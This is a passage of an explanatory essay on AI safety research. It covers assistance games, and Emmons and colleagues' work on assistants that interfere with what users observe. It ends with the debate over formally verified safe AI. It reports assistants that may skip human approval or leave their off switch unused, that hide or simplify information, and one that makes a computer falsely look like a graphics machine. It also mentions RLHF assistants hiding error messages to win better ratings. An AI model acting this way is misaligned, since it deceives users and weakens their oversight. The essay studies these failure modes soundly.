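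The file example does not depend on the players understanding that being asked is itself a signal. The user gives the same answers whether or not she realises that a question means modern code. The results do assume a single decision and no penalty for taking up the human's attention.

CHAI originally hoped that a machine with the right goal and honest uncertainty would leave its off switch alone. These examples show that it may not, even without any of the errors Carey described. An outside observer also can't distinguish an assistant that skips approval for the user's benefit from one that skips it for a bad reason.

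### Hiding information in order to help

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, found a similar problem with what a machine lets people see. They define an assistant's action as interfering with observations if another action would have had the same effect on the world and given the human more information.

In the main example, a user asks her computer for a list of the available versions of a software package. The assistant knows which versions are compatible with her other software, but it can't tell her and can only remove entries from the list. Suppose two of the six available versions would work. If she picks at random from the full list, she has a 1 in 3 chance of choosing a working version. If the assistant removes the other four, her choice is certain to work. In games like this one, the assistant hides something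 under every optimal pair of policies.

Whether this counts as withholding depends on what the user knows about the assistant. If she knows that it removes exactly the incompatible versions, the short list gives her information that the full list didn't. Emmons and colleagues prove that interference is never necessary for an optimal result when it is judged this way, by the assistant's whole policy. They also prove that the assistant never needs to hide anything if it has no private information, or if it can send messages to the user freely and she understands them. In practice, they expect messages to take time and sometimes confuse people.

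People's mistakes give an assistant another reason to interfere. Suppose a user must choose between two settings for a command. One is worth nothing to her, and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A long manual page states which setting is better and by how much, while a short summary states only which is better. If she is noisily rational with β equal to 1 (a larger β means fewer mistakes), she chooses wrongly 27 percent of the time when she knows that only 1 point is at stake. With the manual page, she earns an average of (0.73 × 1 + 0.999 × 7) / 2, or about 3.86. With the summary, she treats the better setting as worth 4 and chooses it 98 percent of the time, which earns her about 3.93. An assistant that maximises her payoff will therefore show her the summary.

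In a more troubling example, the assistant will later choose a computer for the user and has to find out whether she prefers one built for graphics processing. The two computers available now are both ordinary, so her choice between them would not reveal this preference. The assistant therefore makes one look like a graphics machine and observes which she picks. In theory, it could get the same information honestly, but only if she used her choice between two ordinary computers as a code for her preference.

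Some of the results favour assistance games. In another example, an assistant tries to install software on a machine where logging is off, and the installation succeeds half the time. The user can then run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the software is installed and −2 if it isn't. Without a log, the experiment's expected payoff is −0.5, so she doesn't run it. If the assistant turns logging on, she runs it only after a success, and the average payoff is 0.5. The best assistant therefore lets her see its failures. Emmons and colleagues contrast this with earlier work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, where an assistant could get better ratings by hiding error messages.

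Neither problem could arise in the way these papers describe for the builder and the assistant trained with AssistanceZero, because only the plan of the house was private. An assistant that reads thousands of files on somebody's behalf would have private information of its own, so the problems could arise there.

### The dispute over proof

Russell has continued to argue for formal guarantees. In 2024, he co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* with David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and others. The paper describes a family of approaches with three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* produces an auditable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

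Such a proof doesn't have to explain the network. Suppose a network steers the hospital cart and a small separate program can override it with the brakes. At its top speed of 1 metre per second, the cart takes 1 second and half a metre to stop. If nobody in the corridor moves faster than 3 metres per second, and the program brakes immediately whenever someone comes within 3.5 metres, the cart will be at rest before anyone touches it. This holds whatever the network does and however people behave within that speed limit.

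Russell's public demands have been less specific about what form evidence should take. In October 2025, he signed the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. He described this as a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Both this proposal and his 2026 call for safety demonstrations before release would let a regulator accept evidence short of a mathematical proof.

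Critics doubt that proofs about the world are possible at all. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof applies to a system of symbols, and that nobody has a model of the physical world detailed and accurate enough to turn that proof into a strong guarantee about real events. Even the cart's simple task illustrates his point, because the proof fails if a wet floor doubles the stopping distance or the sensor doesn't detect someone behind a glass door. For a system that writes software, gives medical advice or influences voters, the model would have to include people's bodies, beliefs and institutions.

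The specification is just as hard to write. Much of the evidence for this objection comes from CHAI's own papers. Gleave and colleagues note that even putting a peg into a hole using camera images usually requires a learned reward, because nobody can write a good one by hand. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw and colleagues make the same point about self-driving cars, where a reward would have to balance arrival time, comfort, traffic law and much else. They also cite a 2022 result that, under one strict definition, any proxy can be hacked unless it is equivalent to the true reward apart from its scale.

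Supporters of formal methods can answer that many useful guarantees don't require a full account of the world or of human values. The braking program needs an upper limit on people's speed, not a prediction of where they will walk, and "don't hit anyone" is much easier to specify than "do what the hospital wants". This argument is persuasive for machines with a narrow range of actions, but much less so for the general-purpose systems that worry Russell most, because their wider range of actions lets them do harm in ways that a short list of prohibitions doesn't cover.

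Assistance games are another answer to the problem of specification, since the machine learns what people want instead of following a written list. But the machine's prior or its model of the human may be wrong, and in the examples from 2024, even a machine with a correct prior may bypass the human.

The critics' position also has a drawback, because testing alone can't support very strong claims. Russell often compares AI with aviation, where regulators expect a catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by trials alone would take about 3 billion flight hours without such a failure, or more than 340,000 years. Engineers instead test the parts, work out how failures could combine, and add backups that are unlikely to fail together. Their conclusion depends on assumptions, some of which have turned out to be false, but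 other engineers can examine each one. Nobody can yet divide a large neural network into parts with known failure rates, so the strongest guarantees available for a machine like the cart are about its brakes.
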